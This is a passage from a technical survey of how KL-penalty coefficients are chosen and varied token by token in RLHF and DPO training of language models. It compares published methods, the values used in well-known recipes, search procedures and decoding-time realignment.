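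The size of the coefficient may explain much of this. If a model gets one decisive token right half the time and a correct answer earns 1 point, the optimal policy at β = 5 raises that to only 55 percent. The weighted penalty, by contrast, is practically zero at critical tokens, since a certainty of 0.87 raised to the power 150 is less than a billionth. A smaller uniform coefficient might have helped too, but Vassoyan and colleagues varied only the exponent.

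Across nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, and 500 did best, but the error margins were all large. Performance began to decline at 1,000 and collapsed at 10,000, where the penalty nearly disappears even at a certainty of 0.999. The collapse suggests that some penalty was still needed on high-certainty tokens, so removing the penalty entirely would probably have failed.

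The team warns that the useful range may be quite different for other problems, because their model was extremely confident almost everywhere. In a chat response, many positions have several good next words, and an exponent of 150 would remove the penalty from most of them. The policy could then exploit a learned reward model's errors in judging wording and style. The team also acknowledges that the method keeps the full penalty on tokens where the reference model is confident but wrong.

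*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite approach to shorten reasoning. The method keeps the usual β on core reasoning tokens. Once a response exceeds its length limit, β drops to zero on redundant tokens, and a separate penalty makes them less likely. This penalty grows the further the response runs over the limit.

### Why DPO needs a new derivation

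Varying β is harder in DPO, whose derivation relies on a normalizing term Z(x) that depends only on the prompt and so cancels between the two responses. With a different β_t at each position, the penalty is no longer a multiple of the response's total log-ratio, and that derivation doesn't apply. Working token by token gives

$$\beta_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s_t)} = Q_t(a) - \beta_t\log Z_t,$$

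where Q_t(a) is the value of choosing token a. Now every prefix has its own normalizer Z_t. The chosen and rejected responses have the same prefixes only until their first different token, so the later normalizers differ and don't simply cancel.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (TDPO), faced this problem even with a uniform β. They remove the normalizer by comparing each token's value with the average value of the tokens the reference model might have written in its place:

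$$Q_t(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[Q_t] = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s_t)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

Both terms on the left contain β·log Z_t, so it drops out and leaves a KL term behind. Adding these KL terms along a response y gives its sequential KL, D(y). The TDPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\beta\,[D(y_w)-D(y_l)]\big).$$

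A log-ratio compares the two models' probabilities only for the token that appears in the response, while D compares their probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position. The loss falls when D(y_l) falls, which discourages drift along the rejected response. Zeng and colleagues wanted this because, in their movie-review experiment, DPO's sequential KL grew much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. The loss also rewards more drift along the chosen response.

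TDPO controls divergence at each token but gives every token the same β. In the original paper's experiments, it balanced alignment and variety better than DPO, but *TGDPO* (2025) tested it as a baseline and found its chat scores very close to DPO's.

### Learned masks and sentence scores

*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) multiplies β at each position by a mask value between 0 and 1. If the mask depends only on the reference model and the prefix, it is the same for every possible next token, so subtracting an average removes the normalizer as before. The mask then multiplies both the log-ratio and the KL term.

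They tried two kinds of mask. One is computed from the reference model's internal activations. The other comes from small networks trained along with the policy, and it can set many positions to exactly zero. They also tried learning a separate mask for each of the two terms, although the derivation gives both the same mask.

On positive movie reviews, with coefficients from 0.01 to 20, the activation-based mask had higher reward than DPO at moderate KL and about the same reward as SimPO and TDPO. The learned masks covered a wider range of KL but did not reach higher rewards.

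A larger β led to more zeros in the learned KL mask and to less KL per token. In the objective, a zero removes the penalty on a token, which should let its probability move further from the reference model's. But a token with zeros in both masks also drops out of the loss, so the preference data no longer push its probability up or down. A larger β can also lower KL by itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the zeros.

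*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) varies β by sentence. GPT-4 grades each sentence on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, and a weighted combination of these grades multiplies β for every token in the sentence. The published code maps grades to multipliers between 1 and 2, so β varies at most about twofold within a response. The method then pairs the best sentences of the chosen response with the worst sentences of the rejected one.

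Their derivation counts later tokens in the value of the current one. Write V_t for β_t·log Z_t and r_t for a token's own reward, so that Q_t = r_t + V_{t+1}. Summing over the response gives

$$\sum_t\beta_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_t\big(r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t\big) = r(x,y)-V_0.$$

Each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only V_0 remains. V_0 depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the responses. The DPO loss therefore stays exact with a varying β if β_t depends only on the prefix. Li and colleagues also let β_t depend on the chosen token, which leaves extra terms that their proof omits. GPT-4's grades depend on the complete sentence, so the loss Li and colleagues use is an approximation.

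2D-DPO scored slightly higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, with 30.3 against 29.4 for Qwen2 7B and 27.0 against 25.9 for Llama 3 8B. The margins of error were about 2 points. TDPO scored lower than DPO on both models, with 25.9 for Qwen2 7B and 23.4 for Llama 3 8B.

### Se-DPO updates the weights during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, give each token a credit c_t = β/β_t. They want important tokens to have high credit, and so a weak penalty. With ℓ_t for a token's log-ratio, the loss is

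$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in y_w}c_t\,\ell_t-\beta\sum_{t\in y_l}c_t\,\ell_t\Big).$$

They treat each βℓ_t as a noisy measurement of how much the token contributes to the preference, and choose the credits that minimize the noise in the weighted sum while keeping the total signal fixed. Each token's credit is then proportional to the size of its signal divided by the variance of its noise. A token with twice the signal and half the variance gets four times the credit.

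In practice, the method uses the size of βℓ_t as a proxy for the signal and the reference model's entropy as a proxy for the noise. A tiny network combines the two into a credit for each token, and the method rescales these credits to average 1 within each response. The first 4 percent of training uses plain DPO because the log-ratios start at zero.

The credits change a great deal during a run. In one test, only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were still there at the end. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, updating the credits worked much better than keeping them fixed after the warm-up. The table shows uncorrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for preference pairs labelled by two reward models.

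| Labels | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | DPO | 41.7 | 30.4 | 8.0 |
| PairRM | fixed credits | 42.3 | 31.2 | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Se-DPO | 47.2 | 42.6 | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| ArmoRM | fixed credits | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

With ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO's answers were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but Se-DPO still led by 9 points after a correction for length. The drop on MT-Bench is more worrying, since the Instruct model scored 7.9 before this training. With PairRM labels, Se-DPO scored above 9 in writing but only 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. Its credits may contribute to this, because tokens that have moved far tend to get more weight and so move further.

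Se-DPO's derivation treats each position as a separate problem, with no value for later tokens, so its normalizers don't cancel. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and call their loss an approximation. They argue that keeping the average credit at 1 prevents a uniform increase in credits from enlarging the leftover term.

*TGDPO* defends dropping a similar leftover term by arguing that adding a constant inside σ doesn't change the direction that improves a pair. This is right for one pair, but the constant does change the pair's weight in the gradient. At a margin of zero, an offset of 3 cuts that weight from 0.5 to 0.05. When pairs conflict, the constant also changes which policy minimizes the loss.

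### Weights from the model's own attention

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask the reference model which of two responses is better and have it answer with a single token. They then read off how much attention the model's last layer pays from that token to each token in the responses, which shows how strongly it draws on them. Averaging over both orders of the responses reduces position bias. Their method, AttentionPO, turns these numbers into weights w_t that average 1 and puts them in the same place as Se-DPO's credits:

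$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in y_w}w_t\,\ell_t-\beta\sum_{t\in y_l}w_t\,\ell_t\Big).$$

Words such as "Yes", "No", "False" and "doesn" get some of the largest weights. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the heaviest token in a chosen response has about 33 times the average weight. By contrast, *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a similar loss for instructions with many constraints, caps token weights at 2.

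AttentionPO starts from an RL objective whose KL penalty has coefficient β·w_t at token t. The derivation replaces each response's probability with a weighted version, so it needs only one normalizer per prompt, which cancels. But the objective still averages over responses from the ordinary policy, so the resulting formula isn't the objective's exact optimum.

The paper bounds the total variation distance between the two policies, but the bound is useful only when the weights are nearly uniform. Total variation can never exceed 1, yet with a heaviest weight of 33 and responses of 357 tokens, the bound is about 20 even if no token's log-ratio exceeds 0.01 nats.

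The experimental results are better evidence for the method. AlpacaEval 2 scores here include a correction for length.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 54.0 | 6.73 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.8 | 52.1 | 7.19 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | 22.9 | 38.5 | 6.54 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | AttentionPO | 21.6 | 49.7 | 6.52 |

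Each model improved by about 11 points on one benchmark and scored slightly lower on another. Repeated evaluations of the same trained models put most margins of error below 2 points, but these margins don't capture variation between training runs. TDPO scored only 37.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with the Instruct model, though the team tried just two values of β for it.

The results seem to depend on which tokens get more weight, not just on the weights being uneven. Training the Instruct model with attention weights from the weaker model reduced its AlpacaEval 2 score from 60.8 to 48.5, slightly below DPO's. Training the weaker model with the Instruct model's weights raised its Arena-Hard score from 49.7 to 58.2.

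### Should important tokens be freer or more constrained?

Zhao and colleagues argue that important tokens account for the preference, so the policy should be free to change their probabilities more. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that these tokens need a proportionally stronger penalty because they dominate the reward, which makes them the easiest to exploit. Yet both groups' losses multiply the log-ratios of important tokens by larger numbers.

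The contradiction comes from a step in Se-DPO's algebra. Its reward formula multiplies a token's log-ratio by β_t, but its loss multiplies the same log-ratio by β²/β_t. Under the usual DPO derivation, this loss gives a token with a credit of 2 twice the KL coefficient, not half.

A larger coefficient still doesn't mean training holds the token closer to the reference model. For example, a chosen response might have two tokens, weighted 1.5 and 0.5, at β = 0.1. If the rejected response's token probabilities don't change, the weighted sum has to reach a score of 1.1 for a 75 percent preference.

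| Token | Weight | Log-ratio at the optimum, equal rewards | Log-ratio reached by gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| important | 1.5 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| filler | 0.5 | 11.0 | 2.2 |

Both solutions give the same loss. If the two tokens contribute equally to the reward, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective moves the important token less, because its penalty is stronger. Gradient descent moves it more if the log-ratios can change independently, because each step changes them in proportion to their weights. Real tokens share a network, so their log-ratios don't change independently, but the gradient analysis in the AttentionPO paper also shows larger updates for tokens with larger weights. Both methods therefore probably let important tokens move further in practice, as Zhao and colleagues intended.

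The chat scores can't settle the disagreement, because neither team compares the KL at important and unimportant tokens or tests whether the policy exploits reward errors at the important ones. The arithmetic experiment gives some direct support for a weaker penalty on important tokens. But its reward came from checking the answer, so it doesn't test the argument for a stronger penalty, which concerns rewards that a policy can exploit. No comparable experiment supports that argument.

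Reinforcement learning would allow a cleaner test, because changing β_t there does not change the reward. Researchers could fix a set of importance weights in advance and train policies with a penalty that rises with importance, one that falls with it, a uniform one, and one that assigns the same weights to random tokens. Each version would need several seeds and its own search over the base coefficient. The useful comparison is gold reward at equal achieved KL, once with a learned reward model and once with a program that checks answers. If Huang, Li and colleagues are right, the stronger penalty on important tokens should do better with the learned reward model, even if the weaker one does better with the checker.

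In DPO, either team could run a check that takes less compute. It could rerun its method with each weight replaced by its reciprocal, rescaled to average 1, and record the KL separately for heavily and lightly weighted tokens. This would show which tokens' probabilities change under the loss, and whether those changes cause the higher scores.

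## How do published projects choose the value?

Most published projects take the KL coefficient from an earlier recipe or choose it with a small search. Few explain why the value suits their model and data. The better-documented choices are based on something measurable, such as a KL range, benchmark scores or, in InstructGPT's case, human ratings.

### Aiming at a KL range

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarize novels piece by piece. They describe their choice of KL coefficient as "ad-hoc" and say they picked values that led to a KL range they considered reasonable. Most runs used 0.02, and some earlier ones used 0.01 or 0.03. The appendix that explains this doesn't give the range, which would have been more useful to other teams than the coefficient. The team shifted the reward so that human-written summaries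 scored zero on average, but a shift doesn't change the spread of the scores, so 0.02 could be a much stronger or weaker penalty with another reward model.

One pilot run is often enough to aim at a range. If the proxy reward grows with √KL and the run is long enough to settle, KL is proportional to 1/β², which gives

$$\beta_{\rm new} = \beta_{\rm pilot}\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\rm pilot}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\rm target}}}.$$

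If a pilot run settles at a KL of 80 nats with β = 0.02, it would take β = 0.04 to settle at 20 nats. If the KL was still rising when the pilot stopped, the formula gives too small a coefficient for a long run.

A KL limit is looser than a KL target. The developer trains with several coefficients, discards every run that ends above the limit and picks the best remaining run. This helps when the only available score is the proxy reward, because selecting on that score alone would favour the most overoptimized run. Like a KL target, the limit has to suit the length of the responses.

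Wu and colleagues considered starting each round from the previous reinforcement learning model and measuring KL from it, but reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the summaries. At one point the model strongly favoured summaries that opened with a character's name and the word "reflects". They therefore used the latest supervised model as the starting point and KL reference each time, which is the opposite of a reference reset.

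### Very small penalties in early assistants

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's assistant with a KL coefficient of 0.001, subtracting the penalty from the reward model's raw score. KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually below 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 0.1 points higher is preferred 52.5 percent of the time. The team thought the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and might be unnecessary.

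"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and relied on other measures against overoptimization. The team trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, optimized against one and tracked the score from the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. The team also collected new comparisons and retrained its models roughly every week. Using 0.001 without these measures leaves almost no protection against overoptimization.

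In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers set the KL coefficient to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. They standardized the reward scores, partly to balance them against the KL penalty. They wanted the penalty to stabilize training and reduce reward hacking, but they don't explain why they chose these values or halved the coefficient for the larger models. A better reward model can justify a smaller coefficient, but it isn't clear that this was the reason.

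If standardized rewards were normally distributed, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 would have an average reward 100 standard deviations above the reference model's, at a KL divergence of 5,000 nats. Training can't have come close to that. The main restraint was probably the length of the runs, which lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each and used early stopping based on held-out prompts.

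### Coefficients for checked answers

The 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* (2024) used β = 0.05 in its final stage, which was PPO on mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check. A correct answer earned a reward of 10, so the equivalent coefficient for the more common reward of 1 is 0.005. For the 70B model, the text gives β = 0.7 and a table caption gives 0.07. The caption also differs from the text on the warm-up ratio, so it may contain a mistake, but it remains unclear which coefficient the team used.

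The Tulu 3 team swept coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.01, and in some experiments down to 0.001, while tracking reward, KL and response length. Smaller coefficients led to higher KL, which usually came with a lower average score across all benchmarks. On the mathematics training problems, higher KL didn't reliably raise the reward. With the same coefficient, runs that began from a weaker model moved further from their starting point, because that model had more to learn. A coefficient tuned on the model before the preference stage may therefore be wrong for the model after it.

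KL in the final 70B run stayed well below 1 nat, which the team attributes to a low learning rate. A higher rate had made KL explode early on and hurt the average score. Because smaller steps kept the policy close, the low KL is weak evidence about whether a penalty strength of 0.07 or 0.7 was a good choice.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports a much smaller search for PPO with a learned reward. Its experiments used 0.02 and 0.03 because the gold reward improved somewhat at those values. Gold reward is a better criterion than proxy reward, but early improvement can't show whether a run will later overoptimize.

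For GRPO, *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) took a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001 from earlier work and compared it with 0.04, which it describes as the original default. The smaller value scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three tasks and 0.6 points lower on the fourth. The run at 0.04 was also less stable, and for about 200 steps the model wrote very long and often nonsensical responses. A plausible explanation is that GRPO's usual k3 penalty can produce huge gradients on tokens that the policy has come to avoid, and a larger β multiplies them, even though a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to normal text. A single run at each value can't confirm this.

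Other projects drop the penalty. The developers of Olmo 3, another openly documented family of models, removed it from reinforcement learning (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets the coefficient to zero because earlier work found that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. An exact reward removes the risk of rewarding wrong answers, but it doesn't preserve variety among the correct ones. The KL-penalized optimum keeps correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model, so a study of lost variety could usefully compare a zero coefficient with a small positive one.

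| Source | Year | Method | Coefficient | Reward | Reason given with the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2021 | PPO | mostly 0.02 | learned, shifted | to reach a KL range |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | PPO | 0.001 | learned, raw score | none, but effect thought very small |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | PPO | 0.01 or 0.005 | learned, standardized | none |
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | 2024 | PPO | 0.05 | 10 if correct | sweeps and benchmark scores |
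| *Tulu 3*, 70B | 2024 | PPO | 0.07 or 0.7 | 10 if correct | earlier development runs |
| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* | 2025 | PPO | 0.02 and 0.03 | learned | gold reward improved |
| *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* | 2025 | GRPO | 0.001 | checked | earlier work |
| *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* | 2026 | several | 0 | checked | reward is exact |

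The formulas for Anthropic's assistant, Llama 2 and Tulu 3 all subtract the KL of the whole response, so differences in reward scale matter more here than differences in how the projects count tokens.

### How 0.1 became the usual value in DPO

The usual DPO coefficient, 0.1, began as an untuned default. Rafailov and colleagues say that they did not "meaningfully tune" β in their summarization experiments, and that their results might therefore underestimate DPO. They counted this in the method's favour because it worked with almost no tuning, but that is no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.02.

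*Zephyr* (2023), which describes a widely copied chat model, sets the penalty strength to 0.1 without a sweep. The model's developers varied the number of training epochs instead. After one epoch, the model ranked almost all its training pairs correctly, a sign of overfitting, but it got its best chat scores after three.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also uses a β of 0.1, but with a learning rate 20 times Zephyr's and two other measures to stabilize training. It removes formatting tokens, including the one that ends a response, from the DPO loss, and it adds an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen responses with a weight of 0.2. DPO can make the end-of-response token much less likely, as the experiments at low β showed, so masking it may allow a smaller β than would otherwise be safe.

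*NeMo-Aligner* (2024) follows the Zephyr recipe with a coefficient of 0.0003, over 300 times smaller than Zephyr's, and reports slightly better scores on MT-Bench. This probably worked because the training was short. The NeMo-Aligner run took at most 300 steps at a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁷, while Zephyr's three epochs take about 6,000 steps at up to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Summed over all steps, NeMo-Aligner's learning rate is about 1 percent of Zephyr's, so training presumably ended before the policy reached the huge margins that such a small coefficient allows.

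Even papers that tune other settings often don't tune β. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds a second coefficient to DPO and tries five values of it, with win rates from 11.7 to 23.4 percent. It keeps β at 0.1 as a standard choice. The best value of the new coefficient was different for another family of models, and nothing suggests that the best β would transfer any better.

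### A second inherited value: 5

Projects that use length-normalized DPO tend to set β = 5. This is larger than in standard DPO because β multiplies an average over tokens rather than a sum. The value comes from a search by the Tulu 3 team, who trained an early 8B checkpoint on UltraFeedback. The checkpoint's benchmark average was 55.7 before preference training.

| β, length-normalized DPO | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
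|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

With three epochs at the higher learning rate, the largest β did best and a β of 5 made the model worse. Lowering the learning rate or shortening the run fixed this without raising β, and shortening the run worked best. The table includes no other β for one epoch, so the search is stronger evidence for the combination of settings than for a β of 5 on its own.

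The search also included ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, which scored 55.2 after three epochs. The team concluded that only the length-normalized version improved on the starting model. But the length-normalized version with β = 5 scored lower than ordinary DPO at the same learning rate and number of epochs. One epoch of ordinary DPO would have been the natural comparison.

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with β = 5. Its developers tried several settings before mainly following the Tulu 3 approach. *Olmo 3* also uses β = 5 for all its DPO models. Its developers chose how far to optimize by varying the learning rate, which ranges from 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, and the amount of preference data. They observed that more optimization helps up to a point that depends on the task and then hurts, which is the pattern people look for when they sweep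 β.

The same value of 5 can still mean different strengths in these models, because some of them write long chains of reasoning. It corresponds to an ordinary DPO coefficient of 0.01 for a 500-token response and 0.001 for a 5,000-token response.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) copies β = 5 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ from Olmo 3 and trains with the DPO trainer in the TRL library. Its settings table lists the algorithm only as "DPO", so it is unclear whether the loss divides by response length. For a 500-token response, the margin that matches a 75 percent preference is 110 nats with length normalization and 0.22 nats without it, so anyone copying β = 5 should also check the loss in the code.

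### Changing the value after a failure

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives an unusually concrete reason for one of its β values. The project trained Llama models to reflect people's differing preferences, using β = 0.05 in every run but one. The 70B model trained on preferences for self-expression began ending its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself, so the team raised β to 0.2 for that run, which fixed the problem.

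This repair is sensible, but it makes that model harder to compare with the others, which differ from it in both their preferences and their β. Obvious gibberish also appears late, so a model trained with the smallest β that avoids it may still have lost quality in ways that are harder to see.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, uses β = 0.3 for every dataset, although its training stages range from about 58 updates to 875. β has less effect in a run that ends before the margins grow large, so the same value may restrain the longer stages much more than the shorter ones.

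| Source | Year | β | Loss | Peak learning rate | Reason given with the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 2023 | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries | ordinary DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | none; little tuning |
| *Zephyr* | 2023 | 0.1 | ordinary DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | none |
| *NeMo-Aligner* | 2024 | 0.0003 | DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | none |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 2024 | 0.1 | DPO plus supervised loss | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | none |
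| *Tulu 3* | 2024 | 5 | length-normalized | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (8B), 2 × 10⁻⁷ (70B) | benchmark search |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 2025 | 0.05, once 0.2 | DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 to stop repetition |
| *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* | 2025 | 5 | length-normalized | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | mainly follows Tulu 3 |
| *Olmo 3* | 2025 | 5 | length-normalized | 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | none; kept fixed |
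| *Alignment Pretraining* | 2026 | 5 | listed as DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | follows Olmo 3 |
| *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* | 2026 | 0.1 | DPO with ratings | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | standard choice |
| *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* | 2026 | 0.3 | ordinary DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | none |

### Searching over β and the learning rate

*Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a search for DPO's β and learning rate that takes 15 runs instead of the 35 in a full grid. The developers first tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1 at one learning rate, then tried the best two at four other learning rates. This search can miss a β that works only at another learning rate, though keeping two candidates reduces the risk. Feng and Yang instead chose the learning rate first. With either order, Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest repeating the search for a new dataset and not using validation loss to choose the settings.

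A search can also favour one method by trying more settings for it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three values of β for DPO, but three values of β and five of an additional parameter for its own variant, N-DPO. If the team ran every combination, N-DPO had 15 runs on each model and DPO had three. Even if all settings of both methods were equally good and scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 15 runs would beat the best of three by about 0.9 points on average. Retraining the winning settings with new seeds and scoring them on fresh prompts would remove most of this advantage.

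### Comparing methods at equal KL

Two methods with the same coefficient can end up at different distances from the reference model, so a difference in quality may come from the distance alone. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) avoided this by choosing coefficients that would give roughly equal KL.

They were testing a transformed reward, log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a response that is already good enough. Improvements above r₀ add little to this reward, so training pushes scores up less strongly and the policy moves less from the reference model at a given coefficient. They used a heuristic to predict the KL at which each run would settle, then set the coefficients accordingly.

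The paper lists its settings as α = γ/(1 + γ), where γ is the KL coefficient. For helpfulness, the corresponding values of γ run from 0.09 to 0.29 with the ordinary reward and from 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed reward. If both rewards had used γ = 0.1, the transformed reward might have looked better only because its policy stayed closer to the reference model. At roughly equal KL, the transformed reward still gave higher win rates and fewer responses with very low or very high scores.

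Rafailov and colleagues compared methods at equal KL without having to predict the KL in advance. In their movie-review experiment, they did 22 training runs across several methods, including DPO with β from 0.05 to 5 and PPO with KL targets from 3 to 12 nats. They measured reward and KL every 100 steps and plotted all the results together. This requires more training but shows the whole KL-reward frontier. Neither approach is completely neutral, because an algorithm can increase KL through changes that don't affect quality, as PPO seems to do.

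### Trying several strengths after one run

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to imitate other coefficients without retraining. The method uses the same fact as ε-DPO, that dividing β by λ raises the multiplier e^(r/β) to the power λ. The optimum at β/λ is therefore

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\rm ref}\,\big(e^{r/\beta}\big)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\rm ref}\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta}{\pi_{\rm ref}}\right)^{\lambda} = (\pi^*_\beta)^{\lambda}\,(\pi_{\rm ref})^{1-\lambda}.$$

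The expression no longer contains the reward, only the two models. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the trained one. If the model was trained with β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 approximates training with β = 0.2, and λ = 2 approximates β = 0.05.

The formula applies to whole responses, and normalizing it over all possible texts is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. They mix the logits as ε-DPO does during training, with weight λ on the trained model's logits and 1 − λ on the reference model's. They then convert the mixed logits into probabilities, sample a token and repeat.

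Working token by token makes the result approximate. For the next token a, the true optimum at β/λ multiplies the reference probability by the average of e^(λr/β) over the reference model's continuations. The mixture instead multiplies it by the average of e^(r/β), raised to the power λ. The two multipliers are equal if the token determines the reward, as in a one-token answer, but can differ if some tokens lead to more variable rewards than others.

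Suppose a response can open with A or B, each with probability one half under the reference model. The reward is always 1 after A, and is 0 or 2 with equal probability after B. The table shows how often each policy opens with A after training at β = 1.

| λ | Coefficient imitated | True optimum | Token-by-token mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 47.0% | 44.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 21.0% | 29.6% |
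| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 1.3% |

When λ is above 1, the mixture chooses the opening with variable rewards too rarely, because it underestimates how reliably the stronger policy would go on to the good ending. When λ is below 1, it overestimates this and chooses that opening too often.

The derivation also assumes that the trained model is the exact optimum at β, which real models aren't. Raising λ magnifies their accidental changes along with the useful ones. If training happened to raise a token's log-ratio by 0.3 nats, λ = 10 turns that into 3 nats, which makes the token about 20 times as likely relative to the others. This probably contributes to the broken text that Liu and colleagues saw at high λ, such as the run-together words Zephyr produced at λ = 10.

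The method worked well at moderate values. The team trained a T5-Large model to summarize Reddit posts with β = 0.1, then compared mixtures from λ = 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at the matching coefficients, using PaLM 2 to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and retrained models generally performed alike, even above λ = 1, and a coefficient below 0.1 would have been better in both cases.

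A simpler experiment shows why choosing λ requires a measure of quality separate from the reward. The reward depended only on whether a summary had the right length. Raising λ increased the reward for both mixtures and retrained models but made the summaries worse. Mixing therefore reproduced the overoptimization that comes from training with a weaker penalty.

Mixing logits doesn't reproduce training failures, however. PPO on LLaMA-7B became unstable at small KL coefficients, and mixing the logits of a stable run wouldn't have revealed that. DPO also requires extra caution, because the trained model can be far from the optimum at the stated β. The main comparisons with retrained models used reinforcement learning.

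Generating text this way takes about twice the time and memory because both models have to run. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but performed worse. The sensible way to choose a coefficient is to try several values of λ on validation prompts, then retrain only at the most promising coefficients.

### When a report gives only the coefficient

Eight of the 17 works in the two main tables give no reason next to the value, and four more mainly cite earlier work or standard practice. At least four show results for more than one coefficient. Achieved KL is harder to find, though Bai and colleagues give a typical range and the Tulu 3 team plots it. The 17 works include some of the most copied recipes, but they are not a random sample.

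For reinforcement learning, a reader can sometimes bound the missing KL. If training raised the penalized reward above its starting value, the gain in reward must exceed the penalty, so

$$\mathrm{KL} < \frac{\text{gain in reward}}{\beta}.$$

For a gain of 2 points, the upper bound on the KL is 20 nats at β = 0.1 but 2,000 nats at β = 0.001, which is too loose to be of much use. The bound holds only if the reward is on the scale used in training and the KL is summed over the response.

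DPO doesn't bound how far the policy moves from the reference model, because its loss contains no KL penalty. The learning rate, number of updates and response lengths help indicate whether the policy could have moved much. Readers can't tell from a β of 0.1 alone whether the developers tuned it or how far the policy moved.

If the reference and trained models are both public, as they are for Zephyr, a reader can measure the KL directly by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging their log-ratios. If these log-ratios have a standard deviation of 20 nats, 400 responses give the average to within about 1 nat.
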